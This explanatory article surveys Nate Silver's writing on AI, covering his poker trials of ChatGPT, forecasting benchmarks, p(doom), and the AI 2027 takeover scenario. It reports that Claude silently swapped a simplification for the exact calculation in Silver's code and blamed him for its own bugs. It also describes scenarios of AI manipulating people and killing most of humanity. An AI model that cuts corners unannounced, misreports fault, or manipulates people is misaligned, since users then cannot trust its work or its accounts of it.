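# Nate Silver's writing on AI in Silver Bulletin, 2023 to 2025

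## What has Nate Silver written about AI, and where did he start from?

Nate Silver is an American statistician, writer and poker player, best known for forecasting elections. He became well known in 2008 through his website FiveThirtyEight, which turned polls into probabilities. According to Margins, he correctly forecast the presidential winner that year in every state but Indiana, and the winners of all 35 Senate races. The New York Times licensed the site in 2010, and Silver later ran it in partnership with Disney. Since leaving in 2023, he has published Silver Bulletin, a Substack newsletter about politics, sports, forecasting and, occasionally, artificial intelligence.

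At the end of 2025, Silver estimated in *The Silver Bulletin Year in Review* that the newsletter took up about 80 percent of his time and brought in roughly the same share of his income. He also has a paid advisory role at Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if a given event happens. He is open about the role and has still criticized such markets. One of his favorite posts of 2025 was about their failure to predict the outcome of the papal conclave, where Robert Prevost had traded at around 1 percent shortly before becoming pope. Silver also still plays serious poker. He spent most of June 2025 at the World Series of Poker and went far in its Main Event.

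### A thin file

AI takes up little of this output. Silver picked out more than two dozen posts in his month-by-month review of 2025, and only two were about AI. The newsletter's economics partly explain this. Elections bring in the most subscribers, followed by the college basketball forecast, and posts on other subjects take him longer to prepare, though he finds them often popular. He mentioned "a considerable backlog of AI-related ideas". In early 2026 he told readers that he always has AI posts planned but rarely publishes them. By August, in *Why does everyone hate data centers?*, Silver (2026) was calling the thin coverage a deficiency, since he thought about AI more and more but still wrote about it only occasionally.

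These are the main posts that bear on the subject:

- **Late February 2024:** a post on Google's chatbot Gemini, from the days of a public row over its answers.
- **August 2024, "Welcome to the River":** an excerpt from his book *On the Edge*, about risk-takers more than about AI.
- **27 January 2025, "It's time to come to grips with AI":** an argument that even a disappointing version of the technology will matter far more than the word "chatbot" suggests.
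- **May 2025, "ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker":** a trial of the chatbot at a game Silver knows well.
- **December 2025, "The Silver Bulletin Year in Review":** second thoughts on both of the year's AI posts, in a few lines each.
- **August 2026, "Why does everyone hate data centers?":** a conversation with the journalist Jasmine Sun about local opposition to the buildings that house AI computers.
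- **24 November 2026, "AI is moving way too fast":** an attack on the leading AI companies. Quoting it in a note the same day, Silver (2026) called the situation "increasingly unhinged".

Silver says that he understands politics well and AI "well enough", and that he finds few people who combine the two. He is not an AI researcher and does not write as one, but he can point to his reporting trips to Silicon Valley, his interviews with people who work on AI risk and, lately, hundreds of hours of programming with AI assistants. The Cato Institute's reviewer placed his book *On the Edge* at about that level, as a useful guide for readers who recognize terms like "large language models" and "existential risk" but are hazy on the details. (A large language model, or LLM, is an AI system trained on text to produce text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude.) The same reviewer thought the book so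 much a product of 2021 to 2024 that its topics might not be relevant for long.

### The River and the Village

Silver's book *On the Edge: The Art of Risking Everything* came out in August 2024. It starts with poker and sports betting and builds to AI. Most of the vocabulary in his later posts on AI comes from the book.

The book contrasts two elites. Silver calls the first the River. He told WBUR (2024) that its members are analytical, extremely competitive and independent-minded to the point of being contrarian. The Washington Examiner quotes his description of the River as "a sprawling ecosystem of like-minded people", which includes low-stakes poker professionals. Quantitative traders, technology founders and crypto investors also belong to it, as do effective altruists, who try to work out with evidence and arithmetic how to do the most good. The second elite is the Village. When the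 careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours interviewed Silver, it quoted his definition of the Village as "basically the liberal establishment", meaning academia, the media and government. In Numlock's *Nate Silver, On The Edge*, he called the two groups rivals. He thinks the River has been gaining influence at the Village's expense.

The categories leave a lot of people out. When Silver ran the excerpt in his newsletter, one reader asked where medicine, retail management or teaching belonged, and another replied that most people belonged to neither group. The objection matters less for AI, because many of the people who build the technology, and many who warned early that it might be catastrophic, come from the River. Silver could treat their disagreement as one between people who reason the same way. His later criticism of the political left over AI is aimed largely at the Village.

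The River's members share, above all, a habit of reasoning by expected value (EV), the average result of a choice with each outcome weighted by its probability. A bet that wins $300 half the time and loses $100 half the time has an expected value of $100, and a poker player should take it whenever it comes up. Silver thinks this way himself, but he has seen where it can lead. He spoke five or six times with Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto billionaire later convicted of fraud. Bankman-Fried had said he would press a button that gave even odds of destroying the world or making it slightly more than twice as good, and would keep pressing it. Each press raises the expected value, because half of "slightly more than two" is slightly more than one. But after ten presses, the chance that the world still exists is 1 in 1,024.

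In the 80,000 Hours interview, Silver replied that the rational aim is to maximize expected return while keeping the risk of ruin very low. Elon Musk could buy Twitter for around $50 billion because even a terrible purchase would not ruin him. Another of Silver's complaints about the style of reasoning was that its practitioners give too much weight to whatever they can count. During the pandemic, news channels ran tickers of Covid cases and deaths, but none for lost schooling. He also thought that because effective altruists have less of their own money at stake than gamblers do, they learn less about the limits of their models and can be too trusting.

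The second term Silver took up in the book is **p(doom)**, which people in AI circles use to discuss the risk of ruin. It means a person's own estimate of the probability that AI destroys civilization or leads to a comparable catastrophe. The estimate is a judgment, without the record of past cases that an election model draws on. It also covers both extinction and disasters that some people would survive, so two people who both say 10 percent may have different futures in mind.

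### The Technological Richter Scale

A probability of doom leaves open how much AI will change if there is no doom. For that, Silver built a scale of social impact modelled on the one for earthquakes. Zvi, in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, reproduces the definition at length. The scale is logarithmic, so that an invention at level 7 has ten times the impact of one at level 6. Frequency runs the other way, with 6s arriving about ten times as often as 7s. (With real earthquakes the factor of ten applies to the shaking of the ground; the energy released goes up about thirtyfold.)

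| Level | What an invention must do | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exist as a half-formed thought | An idea in the shower |
| 2 | Get used, but never spread | A family trick for brining chicken |
| 3 | Enter the official record | A patent or prototype |
| 4 | Find somebody who will pay for it | A first commercial sale |
| 5 | Succeed and matter within its category | Cool Ranch Doritos |
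| 6 | Contend for technology of the year | Post-it notes (6.0), the VCR (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | Rank among the decade's leading inventions and affect daily life | Credit cards (a low 7), social media (a high 7) |
| 8 | Contend for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | Change the course of human history beyond dispute | Fire, the wheel, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
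| 10 | Begin a new epoch for the planet | AI taking control from humans |

Other forms of a technological singularity, a hypothetical burst of progress that packs decades of change into a very short time, would also count as a 10.

Taken literally, the two rules give every level the same total impact, because for each invention at level 8 there are ten at level 7 with a tenth of the impact. A single invention at level 9 outweighs a very long list of gadgets. Silver admits that nuclear weapons are the odd entry, since most people in a country under a nuclear umbrella hardly notice them day to day. He puts them at 9 on expected-value grounds, as the first invention that could have destroyed humanity. The scale therefore measures the size of an effect, not whether it is good.

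The scale also has no unit of measurement, so people can argue about where any invention belongs. Silver put the blockchain, the shared ledger behind cryptocurrencies, among the 7s and the microwave oven at 6. Zvi, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought this was plainly wrong and polled followers, who sided heavily against the blockchain. He still thought the scale was worth adopting because it exposes a confusion in arguments about AI. Many people who say everything will turn out fine are tacitly assuming that AI will stop at about level 8. Their only disagreement with people who fear a 10 is over whether AI will reach that level.

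### The record for 2023 and 2024

Silver Bulletin has no known post devoted to AI from 2023, and only the Gemini post and the book excerpt come close in 2024. This isn't evidence that Silver was uninterested in AI, since he was reporting and writing a book that ends with the subject while also covering a presidential election.

His best-known statement on AI from those years appeared on X. In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini (formerly Bard) was adding racial diversity to pictures of people where it made no historical sense. Google suspended the feature on 22 February, according to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI's image generator had also rewritten prompts to add diversity, and that a product with users all over the world has legitimate reasons to do so. Silver was less forgiving. In a post of 23 February, reproduced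 in the technology business newsletter Stratechery, he argued that Gemini was behaving exactly as instructed. He considered the results predictable, since requests for pictures of Vikings or hockey players are ordinary, and wanted an explanation of how a company worth $1.8 trillion had approved this behavior.

Attention then moved to Gemini's written answers. A user had asked it whether Elon Musk tweeting memes or Hitler had done more harm to society. Silver asked the same question, and Gemini replied that it was not possible to say definitively, according to Jewish Business News' *Nate Silver slams Google's Gemini for failing to say Hitler was worse* (2024). On 25 February he posted the exchange and wrote, "They need to shut Gemini down." He thought it was several months away from being ready for release. In another post he said the chatbot had the politics of the median member of San Francisco's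 Board of Supervisors.

The evasion was unlikely to be a fluke, even though the question was a trap and chatbots vary their answers from one attempt to the next, because Silver had reproduced somebody else's result in different words. *The Gemini Incident Continues*, a long account on the forum LessWrong, traces the answer to a general habit: Gemini called the matter complex when asked for almost any moral judgment, even on whether it is right to tell the truth. Google changed the Hitler answer within days, and Gemini began to call the comparison deeply offensive. In the account's own test, Gemini promised an investigation when shown the reply that Silver had received. A quick patch to one answer does little to refute Silver's point that the product had shipped too early. Investors were fairly calm, and Google's shares were down only about 1.5 percent over five days.

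In these posts, Silver criticized a company's judgment and a product's political slant. He did not say that language models were dangerous or weak, and it would be a mistake to read his later positions into the posts.

Silver's 2024 views on what AI would be able to do can be found only in interviews. In Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Risk-takers, Politicians, and Poker Players* (2024), recorded on 22 July, he and the economist Tyler Cowen discussed prediction markets, Bankman-Fried and the effect of AI on sports analytics. Silver also estimated that AI would take 15 or 20 years to become better than people at forecasting, his own trade.

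## How useful and how capable does he find language models?

Silver uses language models almost every day, and his estimates of how much they help him have grown. In January 2025, in "It's time to come to grips with AI", he estimated that they made him about 5 percent more productive. Two months later, he used ChatGPT to prepare his forecast of the NCAA college basketball tournament, which combines more than half a dozen data sources. The sources write the names of the 364 teams differently, such as "Michigan St." or "MSU" for Michigan State. "ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker", published that May, reports that ChatGPT matched the names remarkably well. ChatGPT also worked out the city and state of games for which his database listed only the arena, which he needed because the forecast accounts for how far teams travel. Silver checked the results in about 20 minutes, whereas doing the job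 from scratch would have taken him several hours.

In the same post he judged the models to be somewhere between "marginally helpful" and "incredibly impressive" perhaps 80 percent of the time. By August 2026 Silver thought that AI made building a forecasting model about 30 percent faster. He doesn't work less, but uses the time saved to build better forecasting models or more of them. He also estimated that running Silver Bulletin's copy through AI models removed 70 or 80 percent of its errors.

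The 5 percent and 30 percent figures are one user's estimates of different things, so they can't be read as a trend. The January figure covers his productivity in general, while the August one covers only model building, where the tools had become especially helpful to him. He has not built the same model both with and without AI. The way he works has clearly changed, though. In early 2025 he was asking for short snippets of code, and between March and August 2026 he spent about 700 hours on his sports and election models with Claude and ChatGPT as coding assistants.

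Silver can tolerate the unreliable 20 percent because he nearly always gives the models work he could do himself, so he can check their answers. He also tells them to state their confidence, or to leave an answer blank if they aren't sure. His good experience carries over less to people who can't do the task themselves, since they get the same mix of answers but can't tell which to throw out, the way Silver can when the subject is poker.

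### A hand of poker

In Texas hold 'em, each player gets two private cards, and the dealer then turns up five shared cards: three together (the flop), then one (the turn), then another (the river). Players bet before the flop and after each stage. A player facing a bet can fold and give up the hand, call by matching the bet, or raise. Whoever makes the best five-card hand from their seven available cards wins the pot.

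Silver asked o3, an OpenAI model that he generally found reliable, to simulate one hand of poker. He specified eight players with $5,000 each, forced bets (blinds) of $5 and $10, and a third forced bet (a straddle) of $25. He asked for names and backstories for the players and told the model to draw the cards randomly and honestly.

The first problem was that some players had already lost chips from their $5,000 before any betting. The first few decisions were fine. A player called Vic raised with an ace and a six, Kat re-raised with a pair of nines, and Rocket Rob raised again with an ace and a king. Then the action reached Grace Lin, a math professor playing for higher stakes than usual. She had put in the $25 straddle, and she called for another $625 with an ace and a two of different suits.

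Silver considered this call one of the worst possible plays in poker. Three opponents had shown strength, and Grace probably had the weakest hand of the four. Even pairing her ace might not help, since an opponent with an ace and a better second card, like Rob, would still be ahead. According to a solver, a program that computes near-optimal poker strategy, she should raise with a pair of aces and a few bluffs, and fold everything else. The call was even stranger because her backstory made her a math professor, who ought to know the odds.

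Vic folded. The shared cards were two queens and a four, then another four, then a five. Nobody bet until the last card was out, when Grace bet $500 into a pot that ChatGPT put at $2,070. Silver thought this was far too small for a bluff, because the others had to risk so little to call. Kat had to put in $500 for a chance at about $2,570, so she needed to win roughly one time in six to break even. She was right to call. Rob also called, with a hand that could at best split the pot.

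ChatGPT split the pot between Grace and Rob, but Kat should have won. Her best five cards were two queens, two nines and a five, while Grace and Rob each had two queens, two fours and an ace. When players have two pairs each, the higher pairs are compared first and then the lower ones, so Kat's nines beat their fours and the aces don't matter. ChatGPT also gave Kat's loss as $650, although she had put in $1,150, with $650 before the flop and $500 at the end.

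Silver tried again with Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that takes longer and uses more computing power, and had it play eight hands. It did better but still miscounted chips, garbled poker terms and, in the last hand, identified a possible flush that wasn't there. It also bluffed for huge amounts almost every time a hand failed to improve, but bet its good hands less readily. A bluff of twice the pot has to work two times in three to break even, and opponents who notice the habit will wait with a decent hand and call.

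But o3 answered correctly when Silver asked it, in a new conversation, whether a pair of nines or ace-two wins with those five shared cards.

### Why it knew the answer and still got it wrong

Silver's explanation starts with the number of steps. To simulate a hand, a model must keep track of each player's chips, add up the pot, read the cards and make a sensible decision, over and over. He borrowed a calculation from Benjamin Todd's essay "The case for AGI by 2030". If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets n steps in a row right with probability pⁿ. For 20 steps:

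- 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or about a 12 percent chance of a clean run
- 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, or about 82 percent

Todd rounded these to 10 and 80 percent. The chance of finishing without an error drops below one half at the seventh step if each step is 90 percent reliable, and at the 69th if each is 99 percent reliable. So a modest gain in reliability can turn a useless tool into a useful one, which was Todd's reason for optimism. Silver shared his optimism about where this would lead, but suspected that the models of the time were worse at long chains of steps than Todd assumed. In his experience, they handled two or three linked requests well, but after that their performance often fell "off a cliff".

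The formula leaves out two things that matter in poker: a model can correct a mistake, which improves the odds, and an uncorrected mistake spoils the steps that depend on it. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) found the second pattern in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, where they had language models play thousands of hands. Even the best model misread its own cards about 2 percent of the time, mostly as they were dealt, and the error then carried through the rest of the hand.

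Silver's other explanation is that poker forces a player to move between levels of abstraction. The rules are fixed, and every situation has basically one mathematically correct answer, though an extremely complicated one. Real opponents don't follow it, and their manner and past play reveal information about their hands. The best strategy for a particular table and hand lies between the mathematical answer and these reads on opponents, and a single odd action like Grace's call can change it for everybody. Silver pointed out that small errors matter less in ordinary language, where a misspelled word in a prompt usually does no harm. Good players also vary how they play the same cards so that nobody can read them, and Silver doubted that a model would learn to do this from text.

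*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) offers a similar hypothesis. The models tested can explain individual poker concepts fluently, but in a live hand several concepts apply at once, and the models often base their decision on the wrong one. They also make simpler mistakes. In one case cited in the paper, Claude Opus 4.6 described its hand as a worthless king and queen when it held three fours.

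### Was it a fair test?

One prompt and one rerun are very little evidence about a game with so much luck in it, and Silver did not ask o3 to play poker. A reader commenting on the post argued that because Silver had asked for a story about eight people, the model wrote about poker like a novelist who knows what drama the scene needs but not how the game works. The reader suggested testing the model in a series of real games instead. This objection explains Grace's call well, because a story needs somebody to stay in the hand. It is a weaker explanation for giving the pot to the wrong players, and it doesn't explain why the model lost track of the chips.

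Researchers had already tested language models by asking them for poker decisions instead of stories. *PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gave models 11,000 poker situations in which a solver clearly favors one action. GPT-4 did best of the models without special training, choosing the right action 53.55 percent of the time. Answering "fold" every time would have scored 25 percent. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result is out of date, but it shows that Silver's wording didn't cause the weakness.

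o3, the model Silver tested, later proved to be one of the stronger poker players among chatbots. It won a five-day contest among nine of them, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*, although the field struggled with bluffing and basic math. In *Game Arena* (2026), it won or drew eight of its nine pairings and lost only to the newer GPT-5.2. Such contests are noisy when they are short. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025), which put 17 models at ten-seat tables, the model that came first in one seating went out early in another. More importantly, a model can beat other chatbots and still play poker poorly.

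That requires a strong opponent that stays the same. Provost and colleagues, who work for the poker training company GTO Wizard, matched each model against the company's poker program for 5,000 two-player hands and adjusted the results for luck. Li and colleagues used the same opponent two months later. Results are given in big blinds. The big blind is the larger of the two standard forced bets and was $10 in Silver's game.

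| Player | Big blinds lost per 100 hands | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 136.2 | Provost and colleagues |
| A program that always folds when it can't check | 64.6 | Provost and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | Provost and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.4 | Provost and colleagues |
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | 16.0 | Provost and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 13.2 | Li and colleagues |
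| The same GPT-5.5 with guidance written by poker experts | 5.7 | Li and colleagues |

At Silver's stakes, GPT-4 would have lost $1,362 per 100 hands, more than twice what it would have lost by folding every hand. GPT-5.3 would have lost only $160. Every model lost, but their opponent was a program that plays better than any human. That program also beat Slumbot, the 2018 computer poker champion, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands, which is more than GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.5 lost when playing without help. The comparison is rough because Slumbot's match was in 2022 and the margins of error overlap. Still, "shockingly bad" no longer describes the best models, at least in the two-player game, which has much less to keep track of than an eight-player table.

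The models are still predictable at poker. GPT-5.3 re-raised before the flop only with its very best cards, so an attentive opponent could fold whenever it did. GTO Wizard's program doesn't adapt to its opponents and never exploited this pattern, but a good professional would.

### Poker as a test of general intelligence

Silver acknowledged that computers are already better than people at poker, to a first approximation. But solvers and dedicated poker programs were built for that one job. If a model trained on text worked out a good strategy by reasoning, that would be stronger evidence of general intelligence, so he thought poker might help to identify the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

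He also suspected that the big AI labs didn't focus much on poker. A high score on problems like those in the Math Olympiad, a competition for secondary school students, looks good in a press release, so companies have reason to train for it. He called this "teaching to the test". Some of the answers may also be in the training data. Public writing on poker, by contrast, is often mediocre because the best instruction is in videos, private coaching and paywalled material.

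The point about poker writing has held up. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, a 2026 paper, describes a pilot study in which researchers trained an open model on discussions from the poker forum Two Plus Two. The model then explained hands more fluently, but its grasp of the concepts stayed shallow. The researchers used solver output for the strategy itself.

It is harder to maintain that AI laboratories neglect poker. In February 2026 Google DeepMind and the data science platform Kaggle launched a public poker benchmark with a livestreamed tournament (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). By November, *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) had rated 28 models at two-player poker. This doesn't prove that any laboratory trains its models for poker, but companies can now advertise their poker scores, and the game is a less unexpected test than it was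 when Silver tried o3 on it.

Silver also anticipated that a company could take a shortcut by teaching its model to recognize poker questions and pass them to a solver, much as a chief executive delegates. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Lin et al., 2026) describes such a system, built after training a model to imitate good play and rewarding it step by step did not make it accurate enough. With outside solvers supplying the moves, it played better than previous systems of its kind. Silver wondered whether using a solver would be cheating, and decided that it depends on what you are testing. It is fair if AGI can be a combination of tools, but it would not show that language models can get there on their own.

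Silver had suspected that models were coached in mathematics. When he discussed the subject with the journalist Jasmine Sun in August 2026, the AI achievements under discussion included a disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about systems of polynomials that dates from 1939. Nobody can leak the answer to an open problem, so results like this show that AI's success in mathematics isn't mostly recall. But companies may still get the most progress where they put the most effort. Intensive training can make a model very good at mathematics and still leave it mediocre at a game that nobody trained it for. Silver raised this possibility himself, asking how far the things AI is good at are simply the things it has spent more training time on. He admitted that he had "no idea" whether the breakthroughs were meaningful.

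In 2025 he concluded that progress toward AGI would be patchy, with AI achieving near-miracles at some tasks while people stayed ahead at others for many years. The 2026 poker results fit the first part of that prediction better than the second, because AI is quickly closing the gap with people.

### Shortcuts and a spark

After 700 hours with coding assistants, Silver was complaining about work that looked finished but wasn't, whereas his earlier complaints were about models that couldn't add up a poker pot. He had developed code with Claude for his soccer forecast, including a calculation of the exact probability of every possible score in a match. Claude applied the calculation properly to past games but used a simplification for future ones. The exact version gives the forecast part of its edge, and Silver caught the substitution well before he published anything. In another case, Claude's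 explanation for a shortcut was that the matter hadn't seemed that important to him. Silver objected that people compare his forecasts closely with those of betting markets and care about the difference between 52 and 53 percent.

He had other complaints about the Opus models, a line within the Claude family. They kept suggesting that it was time to wrap up and move on. When a bug appeared, he said, they blamed him 100 percent of the time, though they were at fault 80 percent of the time. Yet Claude spent longer than he had ever seen on a puzzle about how FIFA, soccer's governing body, assigns third-placed World Cup teams to the knockout bracket, and then concluded that the system made no sense. Silver wondered whether the company was saving on computing power. He had no evidence for this beyond the pattern, and Sun thought it plausible that training had instead left Claude preferring some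 tasks to others.

Midway through building his model of the 2026 midterm elections, Silver asked Sol, an OpenAI model, to audit the code. It made ten suggestions that Claude had missed, eight or nine of them quite useful, and he used Sol for the rest of the project. Given a short prompt, it would correctly run a series of statistical analyses on its own, which he described as "the spark of figuring some stuff out". About two years earlier, he had asked ChatGPT for adventurous recipes and it had put miso paste on everything. Despite Sol's performance, he still thought AI was far from being able to do things unsupervised, and he cited the 700 hours as evidence.

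Silver Bulletin rejects one use of language models in Silver's own field, "polls" in which AI plays the respondents. In April 2026, Eli McKown-Dawson argued there that these are models, not polls, because they collect no new information about what people think. Silver added that as AI makes statistical inference easier, original data becomes more valuable.

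## How fast and how dangerous does he think AI progress will be?

In "It's time to come to grips with AI" (January 2025), Silver called his position "relative agnosticism". He sided neither with the doomers, who expect AI to end in catastrophe, nor with the accelerationists, who want companies to build it as fast as possible. He was much firmer that even a bearish forecast had to place AI at a high 7 or a low 8 on his Technological Richter Scale, about where he puts social media and the internet. That December, he put the post's pessimistic case at the 10th percentile of reasonable expectations.

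The post sorts opinion by whether people think AI is among the most important technologies ever and whether they think it is good or bad on balance. Doomers and accelerationists agree that it is that important but disagree about whether it is good. Silver was writing against a third group, who think AI is minor and bad. In August 2026, he recalled that when he wrote the post, parts of the left were dismissing AI as a useless, error-prone chatbot while worrying about its effects on equity and the environment. The fourth group regards AI as handy office software and little more. Silver's minimum estimate of AI's importance nearly rules out both views that it is minor. He was less sure whether AI would be good or bad, and saw a middle outcome between utopia and ruin that was comparable to the Industrial Revolution.

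### What the 5 to 10 percent rests on

Silver's p(doom) was in line with what he called an expert consensus of 5 to 10 percent. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 percent, the bottom of that range, and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The much higher mean implies that a minority gave very high numbers.

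The figure of 5 to 10 percent fairly describes the middle of the survey's answers, but they vary so widely that "consensus" is a generous word. The survey's report, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), found that between 41.2 and 51.4 percent of respondents put the chance above 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. Other groups give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience of a talk at Harvard gave an average answer of 50.5 percent to a similar question before the talk. The paper suggests that part of the gap came from who chooses to attend such an event.

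Some critics reject any attempt to put a probability on existential risk from AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that such numbers present speculation as measurement. Silver's argument is less vulnerable to this objection because it doesn't need a precise figure. He would have reason to worry about ruin whether the probability were 2 percent or 10.

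Silver also doubts the value of what AI companies promise. In the August 2026 conversation, he described their pitch as a "90-10 gamble", with a 10 percent chance of destroying all value in the universe and a 90 percent chance of a utopia in which nobody has to work. He doesn't want that utopia. He likes things as they are, when he can give ChatGPT an error log at two in the morning and get to bed sooner. This is a serious objection in terms of expected value, because only an enormous benefit could justify a 10 percent risk of ruin.

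### AI 2027 and the missing politics

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, tested Silver's views on speed. Its writers included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander. In their story, AI takes over AI research, improves faster and faster, and becomes far more intelligent than people. The story then splits into two endings. In one, AI kills most of humanity with chemical agents and uses drones on the survivors. In the other, developers slow down and manage to build aligned AI, which pursues human interests instead of only appearing to, and living standards soar.

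Silver discussed the scenario AI 2027 for a whole episode of Risky Business, the podcast he hosts with the writer and poker player Maria Konnikova (*Will AI Radically Change the World by 2027?*, 2025). He disclosed that some of the scenario's writers had asked him in February for feedback on a draft. He thought the project was amazing, and he found the part of the story up to 2026 smart and detailed. He noted that the two endings differ less than they seem to, since both assume remarkably fast technological growth. He said the happy ending would leave a lot of time for poker, but it didn't strike him as utopian.

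Silver's big criticism of the AI 2027 draft was "where is the politics?" He searched it for Trump's name and didn't find it. The published version includes unnamed politicians and tracks the approval rating of "OpenBrain", its stand-in for OpenAI. Silver remembered that rating as less negative in the draft, and thought the writers had lowered it partly in response to his comments.

The politics missing from AI 2027 affects its timetable as well as its realism, because a process can go only as fast as its slowest part. Silver said that owning the world's fastest computer is no help if there is a power outage in your neighborhood. He pointed to how long it takes to put up a building or open a subway station in the United States. He said he would bet money against the brain uploading and nanobot swarms in the later chapters arriving on schedule, though he might give them more probability if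 the timeline were doubled. Konnikova replied that in the scenario AI also speeds up construction, perhaps a hundredfold, but she agreed that human workers would still have to do some of it.

Silver was closer to the writers on intelligence itself. He thought AI was already nearly at AGI, if AGI means doing most desk work competently. He didn't take for granted that AI would become superhuman, because that requires it to extrapolate reliably beyond the data it learned from. He conceded that superhuman AI might even be the most likely outcome, but a trend line can't establish that. Anyone who had extended Japan's growth in the 1980s, for example, would have expected Japan to take over the world.

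The hosts disagreed most about persuasion. In the scenario, AI becomes very good at manipulating people, which Silver doubted because people are stubborn and will know they are talking to a machine. He said the best way to play against a chatty poker opponent is to ignore the talk. Konnikova, who has spent time with con artists, said that the best ones don't look like salesmen and that their victims don't know anyone is persuading them. An AI, she said, could sway opinion just by how it summarizes a report. Silver's argument doesn't answer this example well, because it assumes that people know when to be on guard. He made a better argument in a September 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power*, where he said that a fundraising email that works well the first time stops working once people have seen it 50 or 100 times. That limits mass campaigns more than it limits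 a trusted assistant. At the end of the podcast, Konnikova said that reading the scenario had slightly raised her p(doom), while Silver said it had made him more interested in learning Chinese.

By August 2026, Silver had turned his complaint about politics into a dilemma. He argued that a transformation as fast as the one in AI 2027 can't happen while politics carries on as normal. Either politics breaks down, as it did when the American and French Revolutions accompanied the Industrial Revolution, or the scenario is politically impossible and something in the forecast must be wrong. He didn't know which. He did credit AI 2027 with making its imaginary laboratory very unpopular.

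Only the second possibility counts against the forecast, and it counts least against the most extreme part. Jasmine Sun told Silver that AI companies see opposition to data centers as a minor roadblock, because moratoriums mostly stop new construction. People who expect a takeoff, a very rapid rise in AI abilities, within four years think the centers already being built are enough. Politics has more time to interfere afterwards, when AI has to be put to work. In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander largely agrees, calling regulation a very strong argument for a long delay. But he notes that it has held up Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years, and that some jobs won't need government approval.

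### Second thoughts in 2025

Silver's expectations rose and then fell during the year. In March he was "feeling the AGI", as he put it in his year-end review, because language models were speeding up work on his basketball forecast. In May the poker test led him to discount an extremely fast takeoff. But Silver Bulletin still called language models "closer to underrated than overrated", and he still expected something that most people would recognize as AGI.

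In July 2025, Silver told Tyler Cowen that AI progress over the past year was at about the 40th percentile of what he had expected, a little below the middle of his range (Conversations with Tyler, *Nate Silver on Life’s Mixed Strategies*, 2025). He also said he was less convinced than before that there would be an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly makes itself more intelligent, then added that he had probably never been convinced. He saw a big gap between AI that is roughly as good as people at desk jobs and AI that is superhuman or can do physical labor, and he thought others were much too quick to jump from one to the other.

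His clearest odds come from the September interview. He told ChinaTalk that he gave:

- a 25 percent chance that AI "just blows our socks off" on a relatively short timeline
- a 25 percent chance that it does so later, one to three decades out
- a 50 percent chance that it becomes very important without fundamentally reshaping human dynamics across many fields

Silver described even the last group, the less dramatic half of his forecast, as more important than the internet or the automobile, both of which are 8s on his scale. That is still above the bearish case he had set in January, and his doubts were mostly about the top of the range.

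In December he wrote that his timelines had "slightly lengthened" and that the January post could read as slightly too confident. Early in 2026 he noted that bullishness about AI had returned, but he declined to give his own odds of a singularity, so the September split is the closest he has come to a forecast.

### Cowen and the superforecasters

Silver's most testable prediction about AI is about his own trade, forecasting. In 2024 he predicted that AI would take 15 or 20 years to surpass human forecasters. In July 2025, Cowen recalled this as at least 10 to 15 years for AI to match superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of predicting events such as elections and wars. Silver said that was probably about right, and Cowen called him "way too pessimistic". Cowen's own estimate had originally been two to three years and was now one to two, so the date he expected had not changed.

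Cowen started from how quickly AI was improving. It had just reached the gold medal standard in the Math Olympiad, a year after having trouble counting the r's in "strawberry". He also said superforecasters "are not Einsteins", just disciplined people with good methods. He suspected it would be enough for five of them to write a five-page prompt for the coming GPT-5 model.

Silver replied that the world changes, unlike a math problem. He alluded to the Lucas critique, an argument in economics that patterns in past data can break down when a policy changes because people adjust their behavior, and thought AI models might have a similar weakness. He also doubted that anyone can write down a forecaster's judgment well enough to pass it on. His partner is an artist with a very good eye, and Silver could train himself to predict what his partner likes, but he thought this would leave him with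 a B+ understanding of art, and a B+ trader is often on the losing side in a market.

Elections seemed to Silver especially hard for AI to predict. He said he could probably predict somebody's vote with 90 percent accuracy from their name and zip code, but elections are decided by one or two points. AI models also had no record to calibrate against, whereas forecasters who use polls can check their methods against results going back to 1936.

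A year later the gap had almost closed. In July 2026, Alexander reviewed the evidence in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* and concluded that the best programs and the best people were too close to tell apart. If forced to choose, he would slightly favor the programs in finance and the humans in everything else. The programs are usually ordinary models such as ChatGPT or Claude, with added software that guides them through a long research process. The spring tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus had about fifty questions. Humans came first and second, and a program from the company Preseen came third. Luck matters a lot with so few questions, and partway through the summer tournament Preseen's program had fallen to 40th.

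Alexander also tried to measure the gap over a longer period by extrapolating from Metaculus data. He estimated that in July the best programs scored about 31 points and the site's professional forecasters scored 36, and that AI was gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate, AI would catch up in under six months. Metaculus users gave a 95 percent chance that a program would win one of these tournaments before 2030.

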